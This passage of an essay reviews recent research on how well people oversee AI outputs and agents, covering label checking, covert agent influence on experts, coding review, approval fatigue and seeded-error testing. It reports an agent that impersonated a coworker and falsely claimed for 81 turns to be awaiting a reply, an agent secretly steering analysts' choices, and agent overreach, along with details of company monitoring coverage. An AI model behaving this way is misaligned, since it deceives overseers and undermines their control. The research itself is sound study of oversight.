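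A poor answer key can also make AI help look better than it is. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged medical images before and after they saw an AI's output. By the original labels, seeing the output changed 184 wrong decisions to right and 59 right decisions to wrong, and accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points. By an independent radiologist standard on 27 unambiguous images, it changed 61 wrong decisions to right and 40 right decisions to wrong, and accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. If an AI has learned from labels with the same errors as the answer key, people can raise their score by agreeing with it even when it is wrong. Part of the drop may also have occurred because participants were already right 78% of the time on the unambiguous images and had less room to improve.

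### Other limits of the 416-rater study

Shi and colleagues collected the data for each of the three conditions in a separate study and could not establish that they had assigned raters to conditions at random, so the raters who had help may have differed from those who didn't. They also tested each form of help with only one model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the model.

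Two faults in the team's data show how easily such comparisons can be distorted. Some older answers were mixed into the unaided groups, which raised the number of votes per question on one dataset from three to about seven. Larger groups vote more accurately, so AI help looked worse than it was. On another dataset, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because raters had typed them in an unexpected format, which made Gemini's help look better. The team found and corrected both faults.

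The team also deliberately chose questions that were hard for AI, seeking datasets on which a trial model scored below 70% and rejecting several on which models were nearly perfect. If a model errs on only 5% of cases, people who were right on 37% of its errors could raise accuracy by less than two percentage points, even with a perfect way of choosing between the model's answer and theirs. The raters were not specialists, so the study provides little evidence about how an experienced nurse or loan officer would do.

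I put more weight on the pattern than on the exact percentages. With both forms of help, people's accuracy fell on the model's errors and rose on its correct answers, as one would expect if they moved towards the model's answers. This also fits the mammogram experiment, where readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed.

### Choosing between the person and the model

In principle, an organisation could collect people's answers independently of the model's and have software choose between them. This helps only if the software chooses people's answers more often when only they are right than when only the model is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even with the best rule for each combination chosen in hindsight, the software did on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources throughout.

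Some combinations did better. Choosing between the answers of Sonnet and unaided people raised accuracy on the test questions from 67.0% to 68.0%, but perfect choices would have raised it to 79.1%.

The routers failed largely because models can be confidently wrong. One rule compared how consistently Sonnet answered when asked five times with how much the three people agreed, and used Sonnet's answer in a tie. On unsafe robot tasks, it missed 39 corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. Another rule sent questions to people when Gemini's confidence was low. It sent them only 54 of 3,163 questions, and fixed 15 of the 418 errors that people could have corrected.

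Choosing by subject did not solve the problem. The team used an earlier study to write rules about which kinds of question suit people, then had a language model apply them. This recovered more human corrections but also replaced more of the model's right answers with wrong ones.

AI help can also undo the benefit of a router that sends low-confidence questions to people. One question concerned a trading agent's report to its manager about an insider tip. Sonnet answered it wrongly with low confidence, so a router would have sent it to people. All three unaided raters answered correctly, but all three who saw Sonnet's list answered wrongly.

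### Checking labels before training

Developers often have a model label data first and then pay people to accept or correct the labels, which is cheaper than labelling everything by hand. Any mistake a worker accepts becomes a training example for the next model.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

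In one experiment, half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra task marked fewer figures as incorrect and missed more errors. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the experiment for this result, which seems to support making corrections as easy as possible.

But the extra task also made workers reject fewer correct figures, so both pass rates rose, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The effect on training data depends on what happens to rejected labels. If the developer discards them, wrongly rejecting a correct label removes one good example. If the worker has to replace them, the replacement for a correct label is probably wrong and goes into the data. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct them, so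 that rejecting a label creates no extra work for the first group.

The kind of error mattered much more than the extra task. Workers caught 82% of misprinted figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

Checking can therefore make the remaining errors more alike. If a model made 100 mistakes of each of these four kinds, about 133 of the 400 would remain after checking, and 69 of those would be misunderstandings of the rules. Their share of the errors would rise from a quarter to about half. The checked data used to train a model would then contain few random misprints but many examples of the same misunderstanding. The breakdown point would not show this change, because it is calculated over all errors together.

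A second check of each label by another worker would not necessarily reveal the problem. If each of two workers independently misses 69% of such errors, both accept the wrong label 48% of the time and both reject it only 10% of the time. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between workers can make labels look better than they are when all the workers have seen the same suggestion.

Workers can also remove correct labels that they don't understand. The model suggested one correct figure from a BlackBerry table, but workers had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see that it was right. Only 21% accepted it. A developer who followed the majority would have discarded a correct label and, unless the original suggestion had been saved, would have had no record that the model was right.

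### What predicted careful checking

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence, or because trying harder didn't help with the difficult tables. Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey about it a week earlier, and the more sceptical ones missed fewer errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall.

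The time a worker spent on a check was a poor indicator of whether that check was correct. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure, both when they judged it correctly and when they didn't. After adjusting for other factors, however, the researchers found that slower workers missed fewer errors. A developer might therefore use timing to spot people who rush, but not to tell which labels are correct.

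Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect. They expected this to affect how much workers trusted the rest, but it did not. A likely reason is that nobody told the workers how well they had done, and someone who misses an error has no reason to become suspicious.

People adjust when they see an AI tool's mistakes, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people a tool that drew diagrams and told them each time whether it had succeeded. The participants then bid for the chance to use it to win 50 cents. Those who had seen it fail one time in ten bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail five times in ten bid 21. Going by the failure rates alone, using the tool was worth 20 cents less to the second group (25 cents,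 compared with 45).

The annotation experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Ten tables may also be too few for people to get bored. Someone who checks labels all day might mind the extra typing more.

### Analysts who adopted an agent's preferences

Many professional decisions have more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make these decisions themselves.

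*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a trial in which 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect used an AI coding agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for its farms. The analysis involved four choices about method, each with two defensible options. For example, the specialists could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

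KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, without the analysts' knowledge. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option while staying honest, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it 50% of the time, because a coin flip had set its preference. An 86% match is what we would expect if the agent had determined 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the other 28% independently. Many analysts had formed a view before the agent disagreed. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other option than if it agreed with them.

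These figures measure deference rather than missed errors, because neither option was wrong. An analyst may also have had good reason to be persuaded. The 86% is therefore not the share of an AI's errors that experts accept.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. But in an exploratory analysis, its assigned preferences about method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who checked only whether the recommendation followed from the analysis would therefore miss most of the agent's influence, which came earlier, when the analyst decided what to measure and how.

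The analysts' own accounts would not have helped the manager much. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A report based on these explanations would credit the analyst with reasoning that came largely from the agent. It would therefore fail on attribution, one of the ALCOA properties, even if every number in it were correct.

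Working with the agent also had large benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get worse analyses.

This benefit may depend on how people use the agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they completed less of the test.

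The Anthropic trial was small. Its cooperative was also fictional, so the analysts had less reason to resist the agent than if their own reputation or a real farmer's income were at stake. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the main effect is too large to be due to chance, and random assignment rules out the explanation that the analysts happened to agree with the agent.

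The ordinary biases of a widely used model would not cancel out across many analysts the way random preferences do. If an agent favored the same options for everyone, and each analyst independently followed it on 86% of choices, more than half would make the same four choices about method, compared with 1 in 16 if they chose at random. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, and a second analyst hired to check the first would provide little extra assurance if both had used the same agent.

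## People supervising AI agents that write code and run experiments

The workers who checked emissions figures judged one number at a time. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a file editor or a web browser to carry out a task, may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at its work. Its supervisor then usually sees the finished result and the agent's summary. If the agent misread an instruction in its third action and based the next forty on that mistake, the result may still look consistent because all the later work follows from the same error.

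Small error rates also add up. If each of 50 steps independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 40% of runs contain at least one error.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced where errors started in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of them. When agents changed course, they typically tried a different action but kept the false belief that had caused the error. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample excludes successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents recover from early errors.

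Wang and colleagues also describe a simulated company in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only the latest reports would have thought Alex was slow to answer.

### Coding tasks with hidden defects

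In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find a defect in an agent's finished code when nothing draws their attention to it. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python supervised a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's first solutions was correct, one had a blatant defect that made the automatic tests fail, and one had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

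Participants corrected the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure is weak evidence about other kinds of defect. Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had corrected the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

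Between the rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. One participant said that an unexpected failure made it seem that the tasks might contain a trap. The second-round figure may therefore be higher than an employer could expect, since reviewers at work seldom learn what they missed. They also see far fewer errors than in this experiment, where four of every six solutions started out wrong.

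A blatant defect may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants corrected a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a blatant one, and in 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the contrast is weak evidence.

### What the successful reviewers did

Nearly everyone did some checking beyond the required tests. The successful reviewers chose checks that could reveal the particular defect, and understood the results:

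| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

They corrected two more defects in other ways, which makes 28.

In one task, the agent had to write code that totalled a customer's charges and subtracted refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to work out what the code should do before looking at what it does. Some participants instead asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which let the system that made the mistake choose what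 to test. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, AI help also made online raters worse at correcting a model's errors.

Participants did extra checks about as often in the second round as in the first (91% of tasks compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. The improvement seems to have come from better checks rather than more checks.

Beginners in Python corrected 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents did not predict success, possibly because delegating work to an agent gives people practice in asking for code but little practice in finding its faults. An organisation choosing supervisors should therefore probably give more weight to their skill at the work than to their experience with agents.

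Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference must be the time spent making the correction. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they corrected the defect (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured supervision by counting clicks and keystrokes could miss this work. A log of extra checks would be no better, because 37 of the 65 tasks it would list as checked still contained the defect.

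### A scientist and a team of agents at an X-ray facility

The coding tasks took minutes and had known answers. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes real research that took more than 50 hours. One scientist used a team of agents to run three experiments at a US synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, to map how tiny particles pack together in thin films. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and passed work to four subordinate agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and displayed the results.

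The researchers kept every message, and an AI model later traced who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. For errors that the subordinate agents introduced, it found:

| Who caught the error | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
| The lead agent | 12 (50%) | 31 (48%) | 23 (40%) |
| The agent that made it | 8 (33%) | 14 (22%) | 17 (30%) |
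| Another subordinate agent | 1 (4%) | 11 (17%) | 2 (4%) |
| Total | 24 | 64 | 57 |

The messages show only errors that somebody noticed, so these percentages are not catch rates. An agent could also correct a mistake before the scientist could see it, so a low share does not mean the scientist was careless.

The scientist mostly found errors by looking at plots and asking whether they made physical sense. In one case, the measurements had shifted towards areas where the particles packed in hexagons, when the aim was to study areas where they formed layers. In another, the analysis reported the orientation of particles at points with no valid signal. The agents more often found problems in code, logs and files. They also corrected the scientist, who once gave them the wrong data folder and once gave them a value that was off by a factor of ten.

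One error shows why both kinds of check were useful. The agents had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist noticed on the live map that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a subordinate agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. The lead agent had checked the setting but not its effect. The scientist's check, like the refund test in the coding experiment, compared the result with what should have happened.

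According to the audit, the scientist made only one fix across all three experiments. A person can therefore be useful to such a team without being able to fix its code, as long as they know what the results should look like and the agents display them clearly.

Unlike a final dataset alone, the full transcripts also made errors attributable in the ALCOA sense. But each experiment produced between 1,362 and 1,881 messages, more than most supervisors would read. A human annotator checked 21 of the AI model's accounts of corrections and confirmed 18. The study covers one scientist at one facility, and it cannot show whether the rise to 26% came from experience with the agents or from the third experiment's more demanding analysis.

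### How much of agents' work people review

Many organisations have limited how far an agent can go before a person steps in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents already in use or on trial. Of the 60 systems with an answer, 68% took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% took four or fewer. Of the 31 systems whose developers described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to judge the output. The sample was small and drew heavily on the researchers' own networks. The answers date from 2025, so the limits may be looser now.

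A more recent case study, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), counted how often people had to steer or correct agents working on a company's finance software. The median was two interventions per request and the mean was 2.9. The company was describing its own product, and an intervention could be a clarification as well as a caught error.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of the companies' internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. This is on-the-loop review for dangerous behaviour, separate from ordinary code review.

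Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in agents' transcripts to test both companies' automated monitors. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers, so the share of failures they catch is unknown. A problem may also continue for some time after it is detected. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

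How much review an organisation needs depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Two agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. The first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases to reach a reliability of 76%, while the second needed them to review 29.6%. A likely reason is that the second agent's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so more of its errors went to a person.

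Chatrath and colleagues assumed how accurate the reviewers would be rather than measuring it, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. Suppose an agent is right on 725 of 1,000 cases and sends 300 to a reviewer, including 150 of its 275 errors. Reviewing those 300 cases raises reliability to 81.5% if the reviewer corrects 60% of the errors among them, but only to 75.5%, below the target, if the reviewer corrects 20%. Both figures assume the reviewer introduces no new errors.

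### Repeated approval requests

Many agents ask for permission before they send a file, run a command or do anything else with consequences. The request usually describes only the next action, which may look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so someone who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

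Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave each volunteer one of four displays:

| Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the next action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
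| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information raised the catch rate from 45% to 67%. The summary raised it further, to 76%, but that increase could be due to chance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which people approved 96 of 238 requests (40.3%) where an agent was going beyond its task.

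Some users face far more than twelve requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who would have to answer hundreds in a session. At the speeds in the table, 200 requests would take almost an hour with the short description and over two hours with the full log. Some users therefore let the agent do everything without asking. Of the 290 reports about agents and files that the paper examined, 80 involved such automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not make a command's effect clear. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts, partly from fatigue and time pressure.

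The best measurements of how reviewing changes over months come from code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects during 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the share of changes they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

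Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who were merely gaining justified trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But comments are a poor measure of how closely someone inspects code, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during the year. The rise in approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which suggests that the updates weren't the only cause, though reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. To tell whether reviewers grew careless or the code improved, researchers would have to count the defects in the changes that reviewers approved early and late.

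## Proposals to redesign, reduce or replace human review

Yu and colleagues could not tell whether code reviewers had grown careless, because nobody knew how many defects they had approved. An organisation that plants errors knows how many there are, so these seeded errors are central to proposals to keep human review and measure it. Critics of review propose requiring evidence that it works before relying on it, limiting it to selected cases, or leaving more of the checking to software.

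### How a seeded-error programme works

The organisation first decides which kinds of error matter and collects examples. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two sources of examples. Staff can alter a correct AI output, for instance by changing a dose, or reuse the model's past mistakes that people corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce, but reviewers may learn to spot them if they don't resemble the model's natural mistakes. Past mistakes look natural, but the collection omits any that nobody noticed, so a catch rate measured on it will probably be too high. Experts could fill that gap by re-examining a random sample of approved outputs and adding the errors they find.

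Software then mixes the seeded errors into the ordinary queue at random, perhaps one item in 20. Reviewers know that the programme exists but not which items are seeded. The software must also hold back every seeded item after review, so that a planted wrong dose never reaches a patient's record, even if a doctor approves it.

A seeded error counts as caught only if the reviewer rejects the output or corrects that error. Other edits do not count, because many physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues edited a faulty draft and left the error in. The organisation should also count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining.

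Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 percentage points, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If a tenth of the model's outputs are wrong and the reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones, a catch rate in that range leaves errors in about 3% to 6% of the accepted outputs.

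Greater precision takes many more items:

| Seeded errors | Margin of error at a 60% catch rate | Items reviewed, with one seeded in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points | 200 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 1,000 |
| 200 | ±7 points | 4,000 |
| 370 | ±5 points | 7,400 |

Fifty seeded errors are enough to tell a good reviewer from a useless one, but not to rank staff, because two equally good reviewers could easily score 15 percentage points apart by chance. Fifty are also too few to measure several kinds of error separately, since five kinds would leave ten examples of each.

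A test with fifty known errors can be enough to confirm that a reviewer performs very well. A reviewer who catches all fifty has a true catch rate of at least 94%, with 95% confidence. If the reviewer misses one, that lower limit drops to just under 91%, slightly less than the rate needed to bring a 10% error rate down to 1%.

These margins account for chance, but not for the possibility that seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. The workers who checked emissions figures missed most errors involving the reporting rules, so a programme seeded only with misprints would have made them look far better than they were.

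Seeding also changes the work being measured, because it makes errors more common. If 1% of a model's outputs are wrong and the organisation seeds another 5%, reviewers meet errors about six times as often as before. This may keep them alert, but their catch rate could fall once the programme stops.

### Overrides, time limits and unaided practice

Override rates are more useful when the organisation also knows the model's error rate, which experts can estimate by re-examining a random sample of outputs. If the model errs on 5% of outputs and a reviewer rejects 1%, the reviewer is catching at most a fifth of the errors. The comparison can show that a reviewer is missing errors, but not that they are catching them, because a reviewer who rejects 5% may be catching every error or none.

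Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that fail to rise when the work gets more complex. A minimum time per item would be easy to defeat, since a reviewer can leave the page open and do something else. It would be better to cap the number of items per shift, based on the pace at which competent reviewers start to miss more seeded errors in timed tests.

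*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence on how having less time affects reviewers. When promotions cut the hours patent examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve the skill that review depends on. For example, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day could write one unaided. These notes would also provide a few training examples that the model had not influenced, and a benchmark for judging whether the doctor does better with AI than alone. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough to prevent a loss of skill.

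The objection to this measurement is that it is workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues accept this about their own proposals, and warn that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to look for planted errors rather than real ones. Measurement also does not by itself fix a faulty review. If a bank planted false entries in an applicant's file, a loan officer who sees only the AI's score would miss them all, and would need access to the file to do better. But without the test, the bank might never learn that its review was useless, so the objection is a better argument for limiting who sees individual reviewers' results than for abandoning the tests.

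### The case against review as a default safeguard

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such policies can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Yet the promise that an official has the last word makes a flawed tool seem acceptable, so an agency adopts one it might otherwise have rejected. When the tool harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who failed to stop it.

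Green would therefore make the institution responsible before the tool is in use. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only with democratic approval. For example, a county that wanted a risk score for its child-abuse hotline might have to test its screeners on recorded calls, some with faulty scores.

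Newer evidence supports the claim that oversight makes algorithms seem legitimate. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human judge's. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if only briefly, though among Black liberal participants the gap only narrowed. The experiments measured opinions about hypothetical cases, not what agencies do, but they suggest that an agency could win public acceptance with very little real review.

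That finding also weakens Green's remedy. If minimal review satisfies the public, the public may approve tools that have only minimal review, and most of the protection would have to come from the evidence that the agency must produce first.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too broad. Hotline staff in Allegheny County often departed from wrong scores, and in the Colorado trial children seem to have been safer when workers had a score to consider. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a narrower mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to fix an algorithm's weaknesses and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. The Allegheny staff could contribute something because they had heard the call, but a person without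 such an advantage may contribute little.

A second reply to Green is that waiting may do harm, because while an agency gathers evidence it keeps making decisions the old way, which may be worse than using the tool. This reply has some force for a tool that has already done well in trials elsewhere, but much less for an untested one, because the agency has no evidence that waiting does harm.

Mitchell and colleagues add that people may get worse at review the longer they do it. They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to people who supervise AI agents, arguing that the supervision itself erodes their skill.

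They also describe how this decline could spread to the agent. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired user approves plans that are short, confidently worded and easy to skim. If the developer trains on those approvals, the next version produces more such plans, which are even harder to check properly. In terms of the earlier theory, the verifier's standards fall as the model is trained to satisfy them, and more rounds of training make both the review and the plans worse.

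Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions while it is still working. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. The evidence for a lasting decline comes mostly from self-reports and from other activities, such as essay writing, and no study they cite follows the same supervisors of agents for years. Unlike Green's, their remedy is for developers and employers to support reviewers better, with breaks, rotation, practice and planted errors. Few of these measures have been tested on people who supervise agents.

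### Why vigilance costs more as the model improves

Reviewers may also stop checking because it isn't worth their while. The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer the errors, the less often careful checking makes a difference, and the more an employer has to pay for it. *When better AI makes oversight harder*, a summary from Wharton, the business school where both work, explains that a firm may then sensibly accept occasional failures, delay a better model, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which reports an experiment with recruiters, similarly concludes that people and AI together may perform best when the AI is of lower quality.

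In a model that Yin and colleagues use, catching a share *c* of the errors costs a worker *c*²/2 dollars of effort per item, so perfect checking costs 50 cents. The employer pays *R* dollars for each item that ends up correct, and the AI's error rate is *e*. Checking then earns the worker an average of *R* × *e* × *c* dollars per item, and the worker does best by choosing *c* = *R* × *e*.

To get a catch rate of 80%, the employer has to pay $8 per correct item when the model errs 10% of the time, and $80 when it errs 1% of the time. In the second case, a worker who checked nothing would still earn $79.20 per item on average, because the model is right 99% of the time.

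Random spot checks don't stop workers from copying the model, since a worker who does so passes nearly all of them. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero.

Seeded errors avoid this problem because the employer controls how common they are. If 5% of items contain a seeded error and the employer pays $16 for each one the worker corrects, the worker again chooses a catch rate of 80%. The bonuses average 64 cents per item, whatever the model's own error rate.

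Real reviewers are not paid this way, and many care about their patients, their licence or their reputation. Payment also can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. A bonus made no difference to the workers who checked emissions figures, though the bonus was small. The result is most relevant to hired annotators, whose approvals often become training data.

An employer may also be right to let reviewers become less vigilant. If a model errs 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects 80% of the errors, 20 errors remain in 1,000 items. A model that errs 1% of the time leaves ten with no review at all. Whether the employer should pay to remove those ten depends on how much harm they do.

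### Sending people only selected cases

If reviewers' attention is scarce, an organisation can direct it to the items where review is most likely to matter. Naito expresses the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time needed to review one item properly and *C* is the time reviewers have. A reviewer with six hours a day who needs four minutes per note can check 90 notes. If 180 arrive, the reviewer can either leave half unread or give each one two minutes.

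Hiring more reviewers may not help for long. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. Naito instead proposes limiting how much material enters review at patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. Items beyond the limit would wait, which might delay urgent and honest claims. Naito estimates that the scheme would gain about three years, but this rests on assumed growth rates. Hospitals are in a better position because the number of patients limits the number of notes.

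Confidence thresholds are used to select cases for human review based on the model's confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put less effort into a case when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to automate cases with confident predictions and give the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier experiment with radiologists, similarly recommended giving each case to either a person or the AI, but rarely to a person with AI help.

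Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the 300 with the lowest model confidence include 70 of the errors. A reviewer who reads all 1,000 and catches 40% of the errors stops 40. A reviewer who spends the same total time on only the 300 has more than three times as long for each, and stops more errors overall if they catch more than 57% of the 70.

But nobody would review the 30 errors among the confident cases, and models can be wrong even when their confidence is high, as they were on many of the online raters' questions. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the confident cases. If a fault affects 1% of those cases, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. A reviewer may still not recognise it, and some faults show up only in trends.

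Yin and colleagues show that, to estimate an average, people should check each kind of item in proportion to the typical size of the model's error on it. If errors are three times as large for one group, people should check that group three times as often. Combined with seeded errors, this cut the budget for a given precision by about 80% on survey data, but the workers were simulated and responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes. Even when the average is accurate, errors in people's unsampled records remain uncorrected.

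If a European bank lets software refuse applicants without human review when the software's confidence score is high, those refusals are solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank would need one of the article's exceptions to make them, even if its staff carefully reviewed all the other applications.

### Judging first

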